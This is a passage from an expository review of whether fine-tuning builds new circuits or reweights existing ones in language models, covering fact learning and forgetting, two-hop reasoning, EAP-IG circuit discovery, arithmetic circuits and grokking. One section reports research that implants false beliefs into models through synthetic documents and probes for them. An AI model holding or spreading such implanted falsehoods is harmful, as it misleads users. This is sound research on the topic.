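Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, which is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Each place x has a key k(x), the vector that represents it inside the network. Each country y has a direction u(y), and moving the output in that direction raises the country's score. The memory is a sum with one term for every stored fact:

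W = Σ u(country of x) k(x)ᵀ

The network looks up Milan by multiplying W by k(Milan), and it scores each country y as u(y) · W k(Milan). If all keys had length one and were perpendicular, every term except Milan's would be zero, and the result would be exactly the direction for Italy. Real keys overlap, so each city with a key similar to Milan's adds a small multiple of its own country's direction to the result.

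A training step on a new fact adds one more term. For "Bergadena is in Greece", the gradient of the usual training loss gives

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the country directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. As the model becomes sure of Greece, ū approaches u(Greece) and the update shrinks towards zero. The same step changes Milan's score for any country y by

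η [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

The first bracket is the strength of the push towards or away from country y. The second is the overlap between the keys, which determines how much of that push reaches Milan. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan, and learning the new fact raises Greece by 10 points relative to Italy for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.3, Greece also gains 3 points on Italy for Milan, so the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, Greece gains only half a point, and the model still puts Milan in Italy.

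When the model learns M new facts, their pushes partly cancel, and the net push grows with the square root of S = M × (mean squared overlap). The chance of forgetting an old fact therefore rises with S and falls with the lead its answer had before fine-tuning. The prediction about the lead fits a separate result from the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which accuracy on facts outside the training data fell by about 21 points for MaybeKnown facts and about 13 for HighlyKnown ones.

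The account fits the results poorly if the measured similarities are used directly. A million coded names with a similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names give at most 10,000, even if every overlap is 1. The coded names should then cause far more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Raw cosine similarity may overstate the overlap that matters, since representations of quite different words often share a large component. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and it seems right to treat it that way.

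It also assumes that new facts enter the same store as old ones, so it cannot prove that they do. The interference is better evidence of a shared store, because there is no obvious reason why a separate mechanism for the new facts would damage the model's knowledge of Milan. A separate mechanism that responded to every city-like name might still do so.

The damage is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, first training the model on Known facts for one epoch and keeping a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained the model on the full mixture, with an added loss term that penalized moving its output probabilities away from the teacher's. After 50 epochs the model had learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts and still answered 90.8% of the other HighlyKnown questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 94.6% and 78.0%. Penalties on changes to the weights did much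 less, which makes sense in the associative memory because the size of a weight change does not depend on which old keys it overlaps. The best alternative to self-distillation, LoRA with a rank of 64, kept 83.4%.

Forgetting is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning is unsuited to adding facts. The model had room for both old and new facts, but ordinary training added the new ones without protecting the old ones.

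### Do models use new facts or only recite them?

If a model's old mechanisms can use a newly learned link, the model should be able to do more with it than repeat a training answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each of 24 such facts, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on a mix of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents, which included news articles and textbook passages, took the fact for granted.

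The models used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. The baking model, for example, used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The false facts also changed rough numerical estimates several steps removed from them, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the false facts persisted through four rounds of argument with another model, and through an instruction to answer from first principles because the model had just been fine-tuned on something false. Those that contradicted basic science were less robust. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

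False facts in a prompt had some of the same effects on reasoning as false facts trained in with documents, but the model gave them up much more readily under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in their prompts and found that these beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those trained in with documents.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of the falsehoods inside the model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained linear classifiers on its internal activity to separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. The classifiers identified most of the implanted falsehoods but could not tell the most plausible ones from ordinary knowledge. Even when a classifier flagged a falsehood, the model may still have believed it, because the classifier could have been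 detecting a trace of the synthetic documents' unusual style.

These results suggest that ordinary reasoning can draw on new content, but they may overstate how far it can do so. The training documents came from detailed descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences, so some of the model's apparent inferences may have been stated in them.

Tests with isolated facts are stricter. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included the same kind of question, with answers, for other families, so the models had examples of the task. The models usually answered correctly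 when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they could recall both facts perfectly.

To work out internally that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing, a model has to identify Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore forced Llama to store the marriages in its first layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but the model still failed. It sometimes succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because training could then link Russ to Showing directly.

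The result changed when only the first fact was new. For example, Llama learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator without writing out any intermediate steps. Over 17 sets of such facts, it knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions. It therefore combined the two facts in about 30% of the cases where it knew both. No pretraining text could have contained the answer, so the model must have used a newly stored fact to look up an old one.

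Balesni and colleagues found this contrast surprising and left it unexplained, though they suggest that a name the model has learned to produce as an answer may not be in a form it can use to start another lookup. Pretraining may have connected the two forms for Scala in a way that a few fine-tuning examples did not for Hay. They did not test the reverse combination, an old fact followed by a new one, which would help to separate the explanations.

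Pretraining can also leave a model with facts it can only recite. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models from scratch on invented biographies until they could complete the text with over 99% accuracy, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people. On questions about the other half, accuracy was close to zero. It improved only when the pretraining text had presented the facts in more varied ways. In these experiments, fine-tuning did not build a way to reach facts that pretraining had stored badly. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that, for facts already in a model, how easily a linear readout could recover them before fine-tuning predicted generalisation from them better than the model's ability to recall them did.

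### In which sense a learned fact is new

Invented facts such as Bergadena's location are new content, so anyone who holds the reweighting view must either make an exception for facts or apply the view only to the mechanisms that use them.

The restricted version fits the factual evidence well, because existing attention can retrieve new facts and existing lookups can start from them. Whether any new structure appears depends partly on how finely one divides the network. If the nodes of a circuit are whole attention heads and MLP layers, a new fact can leave the circuit diagram unchanged. At a finer level, some neurons begin responding to a name and writing the associated answer, which one could call a very small new mechanism. But if each stored fact counts as a mechanism, a single new fact refutes the reweighting view without settling whether training builds new mechanisms for larger abilities.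 None of these experiments compared complete circuits for facts before and after training, although studies of continued pretraining do.

Learning new facts also lets a model answer questions it couldn't answer before, but we can infer little about its reasoning from this. Pass@k can even hide the gain, since there are only about 200 countries and a base model that samples enough answers will eventually guess that Bergadena is in Greece.

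## Does fine-tuning rewire circuits when it teaches a task the model could not do?

A model can store a new fact without changing how it retrieves facts, so teaching it facts is a weak test of whether training builds new structure. Arithmetic is a better test because a model that usually gets multiplication wrong has no reliable procedure to reuse, so fine-tuning may have to build one.

Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic for this reason. Prakash and colleagues had found the old circuit still at work after fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by changing the connections between components. Their measurements show real changes inside the models but cannot distinguish a new connection from an old one that has become stronger.

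### Arithmetic that the base model did badly

The main experiments used Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, and five types of arithmetic problem. Each data set had 2,000 to 5,000 problems, and addition and subtraction had five data sets covering different ranges of numbers. The researchers trained on four fifths of each set and used the rest to find circuits and measure accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy before and after LoRA training with a rank of 16, so the matrix B has 16 columns. It also includes a harder two-step task that they studied separately.

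| Task | Example | Base model | After LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 46.9 | 96.7 |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 300 | | 18.3 | 78.4 |
| Addition and subtraction, up to 500 | | 9.9 | 68.3 |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 39.8 | 95.5 |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8 | 91.2 |
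| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201, for x = 4 | 32.0 | 97.3 |
| Two steps | (61 − 45) × 45 = | 0.9 | 61.1 |

These gains are much larger than in the earlier circuit studies, but the base model already had some ability. Sums of numbers up to 500 have hundreds of possible answers, so even 9.9% accuracy is far better than guessing. Only the two-step task comes close to one the base model could not do.

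Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They also tried other fine-tuning methods, including updating all the weights.

### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find their circuits, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). In a transformer, each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, and every later component takes that total as input. So there is an edge from each component to every later one, which makes 32,491 edges in GPT-2-small. Testing them one at a time, as path patching does, would be too slow in a larger model. EAP-IG estimates the importance of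 all of them from a few gradients.

The method uses pairs of problems. The clean problem might be "12 + 7 =" and the corrupted one "12 − 7 =", which has the same form but a different answer. The model runs on both, and the researchers record what each component outputs. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (average gradient of the loss at the input to v)

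Here z is u's output on the clean problem and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. The loss measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the behaviour under study. An edge gets a high score if the signal it carries differs between the two problems and the loss is sensitive to that signal.

The method averages the gradient over several inputs that blend the corrupted problem into the clean one in equal steps. Wang and colleagues used five. The older method, plain edge attribution patching, uses only the gradient on the clean problem, which can be misleading. For example, the loss might be (1 − t)², where the signal t is 1 on the clean problem and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the signal raises the loss by 1, but the slope at t = 1 is zero, so the older method gives the edge a score of zero. The slopes at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 average −0.8. Multiplying that by the change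 in the signal, −1, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect.

Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for circuits of 1–2% of edges, but on simpler tasks and a smaller model.

To check a circuit, researchers run the model on clean problems while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted problem. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as it normally would. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as

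faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

where F(M) is the performance of the full model and F(C) is that of the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter version that first subtracts the model's score on corrupted problems from both the circuit's score and the full model's score. Suppose the full model scores 10 on clean problems and 6 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 8. The formula above gives 80%, but the stricter version gives 50%, because the circuit recovers only half of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores.

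### What the change rate counts

Wang and colleagues summarised the changes during training with a change rate, which they calculated separately for nodes and edges:

change rate = (1/n) × Σ (changes from checkpoint t to checkpoint t + 1) / (number in the first circuit) × 100%

The sum runs over the n intervals between checkpoints, and a change is any node or edge that enters or leaves the circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Both changed less often as training went on, which the researchers describe as the circuit converging.

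They also compared the first and last circuits, keeping only edges that scored above the 95th percentile. In the addition and subtraction circuits, most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. Edges changed more than nodes with every fine-tuning method and in all three models. OPT-6.7B, the largest, had the highest change rates.

The gap between edges and nodes comes partly from how change is measured, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and nine are replaced, that counts as eighteen edge changes (nine removed and nine added) and no node changes. Hanna and colleagues found a similar gap without any fine-tuning when they compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2-small. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two circuits share divided by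 the number found in either. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15.

The change rate also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and then returns.

| Checkpoint | Circuit in model 1 | Circuit in model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, e |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | a, b, e, f |

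In each interval, one edge leaves and one enters, so both models have a change rate of (2/4 + 2/4) / 2, or 50%. But model 1 ends with its original circuit, while model 2 ends with half of its edges replaced. A few edges near the cut-off can therefore produce a high rate by repeatedly crossing it. The direct comparisons of first and last circuits don't have this problem, and they also show edges entering and leaving.

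### Why an "added" edge may not be new

All the edges exist before fine-tuning, so an edge counts as "added" only when its score rises into the top 5%, which can happen simply because fine-tuning strengthens it. Suppose edges a, b and c have scores of 10, 6 and 5, and the circuit has room for two. If fine-tuning doubles the signal that c carries, its score becomes 10 and it replaces b. The diagram shows one edge added and one removed, even though c already carried almost as much as b before training and b has not changed.

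An edge can even enter the circuit when neither of the two components it joins has changed. Its score includes a gradient, which depends on later computation in the network. If a later layer starts responding twice as strongly to component v, the scores of all the edges leading into v can double.

Either strong reweighting or a new mechanism could therefore have produced the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, and the edge scores do not show which one did. The method can also miss new structure, because a score measures how much a signal matters, not what information it contains. A head could start sending quite different information through the same edges without changing the circuit diagram.

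The fixed 5% makes the problem worse, because every edge that enters has to displace another. It also hides whether the model needs more or fewer connections after training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes an alternative that uses the same edge scores but looks for the smallest circuit that achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance. The circuit's size can then change during training, but an edge still enters by crossing a threshold.

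### How much circuits differ without any training

The reported changes would be easier to interpret if we knew how much two circuits recovered from the same model differ. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes in its literature review that, even with fixed weights, the circuit researchers recover depends on the data, the performance measure and the estimation method.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, including indirect object identification. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the data 100 times and searched for the circuit again. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges, so each has about 28 that the other lacks. Wang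 and colleagues' formula would give a change rate of 56%, although the model has not changed. Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect, and in one case left almost no overlap with the typical circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8. Their figure of 0.56 does not apply directly to the arithmetic study, because many of the circuits they tested had a few dozen edges or fewer. Wang and colleagues also set aside a fixed portion of each data set for finding circuits, which should remove much of the noise from resampling.

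Wang and colleagues ran a stability test. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and repeated the search for circuits. Circuits from the base and fine-tuned models changed much less than circuits from a network with random weights, so the method was detecting something the models had learned. But the test doesn't show that the base and fine-tuned circuits differ from each other more than two circuits found in the same model would.

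The wording of the problems also affects which circuits are found. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2-small. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. They also developed a variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how far the signal moves at that step. Its circuits were at least as stable under resampling, and often more so, but they still differed between templates. Wang and colleagues posed each type of problem in a set wording, so their circuits may partly reflect how the model learned to handle that wording.

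Even a stable difference in edges may not mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a slower method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those with the largest effects. The task stayed the same, and only the tokens to be copied varied, from common to rare.

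The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but the differences had no detectable effect on what the circuits computed. Edges found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, so it is unlikely that the tests were too weak.

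Makou and colleagues varied the input to a fixed model, so they did not test what happens when fine-tuning changes the weights. Their result suggests that a better test of fine-tuning would be to run the original model's circuit in the fine-tuned model, and vice versa. Hanna and colleagues had already recommended a similar test for comparing tasks. They found that a moderate overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether one can perform the other's function.

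Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors worked well in place of each other. Small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions, although the important edges remained in roughly the same layers.

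Owusu and colleagues conclude that this further training changes which pathways matter most, a finding compatible with reweighting. All four models showed anchoring, so it was not a new skill. Wang and colleagues did not swap circuits between models for their arithmetic tasks, where the results would be more informative.

### Do the changed layers matter?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were useful for training. They fine-tuned the base model again with LoRA, using a rank of 32 for the five layers where the edges had changed most and a rank of 8 for all the others. This method, which they call CircuitLoRA, trained fewer parameters than ordinary LoRA with a rank of 16, yet its accuracy was higher by an average of 2.46 percentage points.

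That average matches the mean gain over the nine single-step data sets. Number sequences improved by 8.8 points, from 83.4% to 92.2%, while addition and subtraction up to 400 did not improve. Without number sequences, the average gain is about 1.7 points.

A comparison with random layers is a better test of the circuits. When the researchers gave the higher rank to five random layers instead of the layers chosen from the circuits, accuracy was about 4.0 points lower on average. If the edge changes were only noise, the layers chosen from them should have done no better than random ones.

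Some of CircuitLoRA's advantage could come from training its five chosen layers faster. Those layers usually had a higher learning rate than the others, and the rate was twice as high for number sequences, where the method gained most. The researchers do not give the rates for the runs with random layers. But for multiplication and division, the chosen layers had a lower rate than the rest, and the method still gained half a point over both ordinary LoRA and the runs with random layers.

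Even if the whole gain comes from choosing the right layers, it only shows where training is useful. More trainable parameters in those layers could help training build a new mechanism, but they would also make it easier to strengthen one that is already there.

### What the base model already had

Two other results from Wang and colleagues fit the reweighting view better than their main conclusion does. They found fairly faithful circuits in the base model, before it could do the tasks well. Faithfulness before fine-tuning was 77.5% for addition and subtraction up to 100, above 70% for the larger ranges, and above 80% for the other four types of task.

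A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. The finding therefore means that a small part of the network already produced most of the base model's behavior on these problems, and fine-tuning could start from that part. It doesn't mean that the base model contained a good procedure for addition that it failed to use. The finding is weaker evidence than that of Prakash and colleagues, who showed that the original heads still produced most of the model's behavior after fine-tuning.

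The two-step task gives more direct evidence of reuse. Wang and colleagues merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the merged circuit with the circuit for two-step problems. The table shows how many of their highest-scoring edges each pair of circuits shared.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
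| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union also worked nearly as well as the two-step circuit for choosing which layers to train. CircuitLoRA reached 67.2% on two-step problems with layers chosen from the two-step circuit, 65.5% with layers chosen from the union, and 62.3% with random layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuits for the separate steps approximate the circuit for the combined task.

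If so, the model, which had scored 0.9% on the task before fine-tuning, learned it largely by using parts that also serve simpler tasks. But the approximation is rough, since more than half of the two-step circuit's top 1,000 edges are missing from the union's top 1,000. Some overlap is also expected because any two arithmetic circuits share many edges. The researchers did not compare the two-step circuit with the circuit for each step alone, so it isn't clear how much combining the two single-step circuits helped.

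The missing edges may be important, because doing the separate steps was probably not the model's main difficulty. The base model got 46.9% of additions and subtractions up to 100 right, and 39.8% of multiplications and divisions. If it had combined the two steps with the same success, it would have solved about 19% of the two-step problems. This estimate is rough, since the numbers in the second step may have been harder, but it is about twenty times the actual score.

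The model seems to have lacked a way to pass the result of the first step to the second without writing it down. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented families had similar trouble combining two facts. Fine-tuning on two-step problems must have helped the model connect the steps, unless it learned to get the answers another way. The connection between the steps is therefore the most likely place to find new structure, but merging the circuits for the separate steps could easily leave that connection out. Running the merged circuit alone on two-step problems would show whether the old parts are enough, but Wang and colleagues did not report that test.

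## Does long continued training form circuits that were not there before?

In the arithmetic experiments, the base model already performed part of the computation, so a connection that looked new could have been an old one made stronger. Small transformers trained from scratch are the clearest cases of a circuit forming, because they start from random weights and have no working mechanism to strengthen. They show that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, can build a mechanism. The evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained model also builds one has to come from other experiments, and it is much weaker.

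### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the division problems modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps (weight updates), but showed very little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and approached full accuracy on them only near a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking.

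The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network had to train on roughly a quarter of all the problems to generalise in the time allowed. Near that limit, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen problems tended to rise together.

### How the network adds

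In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The model soon fitted the training sums but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise to the rest.

The network turns addition into rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71. The ordinary sum is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. On a clock face with 113 evenly spaced marks, 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. The angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, and 13 is at 41.4 degrees. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 because a full turn ends where it started.

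Inside the network, sines and cosines represent these angles. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb for the two numbers a and b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far the hand turns for each unit. The attention and MLP layers then combine the four values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

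sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights use the results to score every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others, but with only one frequency, some wrong answers score very close to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed added up the scores from five frequencies. For 55 + 71, with equal weight on each frequency, three of the candidate answers score as follows.

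| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At k = 14, the wrong answer 21 almost ties with 13, and the other frequencies separate them.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, but removing everything except these five cut its loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) by 70%.

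### A circuit that grows before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier copies of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums after those frequencies are removed from its output. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for sums it had memorised.

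| Epochs | Phase | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls on training sums, stays high on others | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly on unseen sums | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit formed over 8,000 epochs, while the network's ordinary scores barely changed. The network's sudden success came afterwards, as it lost its memorised answers.

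Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks all the weights and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Their networks did not grok without it or a similar pressure. Grokking doesn't always require weight decay, though, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

These measures depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could track the five frequencies because they already knew which five the network would end up using.

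*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes grokking in terms similar to the reweighting view, concluding that it sharpens an algorithm "that was already there". The study examined simpler networks without attention and found the periodic structure for modular addition even in networks whose training data contained too many wrong answers for them to generalise. Idealised networks built from that structure reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The same method also gave substantial accuracy with ordinary networks that had fitted their training sums but not yet generalised. However, the algorithm had formed earlier in the same training run. A researcher who used a copy saved just before accuracy on unseen sums jumped as the base model would see mostly strengthening, even though training had built the structure from random weights. A sudden rise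 in scores is therefore a poor guide to when a mechanism formed, and the same caution applies to the sudden rises in reward that some models show during reinforcement learning on new puzzles.

### A circuit for two-step inference

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024; not the group that studied arithmetic circuits) studied a task closer to language than modular addition, answering questions that require combining two stored facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with many combinations of those facts. A real-world equivalent is completing "Barack's wife was born in", which requires knowing that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The model had to give the final answer without writing out "Michelle".

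The model fitted over 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. It needed around 50 times as much training to reach near-perfect accuracy on those combinations.

The researchers traced the circuit by replacing one internal state at a time with the state from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the linking entity (Michelle) and store it in layer 5, and the upper layers use it to look up the year. Michelle could already be read from layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing that state hardly affected the answer, so the model was probably answering from memorised combinations. The state's influence on the answer grew steadily during grokking, so Wang, Yue and colleagues infer that the second half of the circuit formed then.

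This is better evidence of new structure than a change in edge scores, because the researchers knew what information the state carried and showed that the model's answers came to depend on it.

The circuit does not work on every fact the model has learned. Wang, Yue and colleagues reserved 5% of the facts, which the model learned individually but never in combination. Its accuracy on combinations of these facts was still zero after two million steps. They argue that the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and that nothing in training had pushed the model to store the reserved facts there. When the task was to compare two entities, say by age, the model could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and it did generalise to the reserved facts.

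### What happens when such a model learns more facts

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models that already had a two-step circuit and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and their combinations. The models reuse the same weights at different depths, which lets them combine even the reserved facts. They could often answer a question that used a new fact first and an old one second as soon as they had learned the new fact. When the new fact came second, they found the linking entity but failed to reach the answer. The circuit became reliable for new facts only after another long grokking phase or with much more training data that used them.

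Balesni and colleagues saw half of this pattern in Llama 3, which could sometimes use an invented fact to look up an old one. They did not test an old fact followed by a new one, but results from the small models suggest that this order would fail. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that this failure may occur because the upper layers store a fact but learn only to output it, not to reason from it. That could also explain why Llama could not combine two invented facts even when the second was stored in later layers.

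He and colleagues also dispute that grokking creates the circuit. In their models, the path through the linking entity appeared early for the ordinary facts, and long training then extended it to the reserved facts. They disagree with Wang, Yue and colleagues partly because the two groups define grokking by success on different sets of questions. The architectures also differ, and He and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for standard transformers. In both accounts, the path formed during training from random weights, so the dispute is about how early it formed.

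### Two-step questions in pretrained models

A pretrained model that lacks this skill would make a fairer test of fine-tuning. Two-step questions can provide such a test when the prompt contains all the facts, because the model does not have to store any. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and the question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with different wording or answer formats. Ordinary pretraining at that scale evidently does not guarantee the skill.

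*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) found that Llama2-7B guessed at random when a prompt contained a distracting chain of facts next to the relevant one. After fine-tuning on prompts with two chains, it answered correctly with high probability even on prompts with five. Memorisation can't explain this result, so the fine-tuning taught the model a procedure that works beyond the training examples.

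This is one of the better cases against the reweighting view, but accuracy alone cannot show whether fine-tuning built something new. Llama2-7B may already have had heads that could follow each link separately, so that fine-tuning only had to connect them. A working connection would still be new if none existed before. To check, researchers would have to trace the circuit before and after fine-tuning, as Wang, Yue and colleagues did over the course of their small model's training.

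### Circuits during continued pretraining

Continued pretraining continues next-token prediction on new text, often for longer than ordinary fine-tuning. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits during this training. They wrote 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people, totaling about 10 million tokens. Most of the people were fictional, and the rest were celebrities with invented details. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on this text for between 7 and 25 epochs. They used EAP-IG to find the circuits for recalling a person's city, field of study and employer.

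They describe two phases. In the formation phase the circuit's edges change quickly, and in the optimisation phase the edges settle while recall keeps improving. The turning point came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. They located it mainly with circuit entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

P(e) is edge e's share of the total importance of all edges in the circuit. Four equally important edges give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them grows until it has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. The only change in this example is that an existing edge has become stronger, so falling entropy is consistent with the reweighting view.

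The changes in attention heads look more like new mechanisms being built. Ou and colleagues call a head a mover head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the answer comes from the person's name as from the words for the relation, such as "works for". The reverse is true of a relation head. During the formation phase in the two GPT-2 models, the number of mover heads rose from almost zero, mostly in the middle and later layers, while the number of relation heads fell.

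But GPT-2's earlier training included text about many real people, so it may already have had heads that move facts about them. The model has no facts about a fictional person at first, so an existing mover head would contribute almost nothing from that person's name. It would not be identified as a mover head until the earlier layers had learned something about the person. Ruling this out would require finding the circuit for real people in the original model and checking whether it contains the same heads.

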